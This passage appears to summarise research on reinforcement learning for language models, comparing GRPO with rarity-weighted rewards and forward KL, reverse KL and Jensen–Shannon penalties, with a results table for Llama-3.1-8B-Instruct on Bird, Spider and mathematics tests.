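where p(y) is its probability under the filtered model. A wrong answer always gets −1. At α = 0.25, a correct answer gets 1.83 if it is four times rarer than under the filtered model and −0.41 if it is twice as common. At α = 0.999, both values are almost zero, so all correct answers get nearly the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Low values of α can make training unstable because neglected answers get very large rewards, so the method caps them at 10.

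On 200 unseen problems in formal mathematics, the untrained model overtook the GRPO-trained model within 16 attempts per problem. The model trained at α = 0.25 did better than the untrained one at every number of attempts. GRPO made many problems easy but left others unsolved in 256 attempts, while training at α = 0.25 lost only three. GRPO with a strong penalty, β = 0.1, also lost only three, so changing the divergence is not the only way to prevent the loss.

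*The Choice of Divergence* applies forward KL only to prompts that the starting model answers correctly at least six times out of eight. On these, it trains the model to keep producing the starting model's correct answers. On harder prompts, it uses the reward with no penalty. A variant replaces forward KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. Bird contains new questions of the kind used in training, and Spider contains queries from other domains. The last column averages six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

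| Method | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well, and neither regained the original 16-attempt success rate. Applying the Jensen–Shannon version to every training prompt did, reaching 76.6%, but single-attempt success fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

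The choice of divergence affected mathematics scores most, although the training didn't include mathematics. The formula doesn't predict these scores, since two models could match the target equally well on database queries and still differ in mathematics. Training on the starting model's correct answers seems to have protected its other skills. That makes the method a good remedy for forgetting, but its success is only weak evidence that reverse KL causes the loss of variety on the training prompts.
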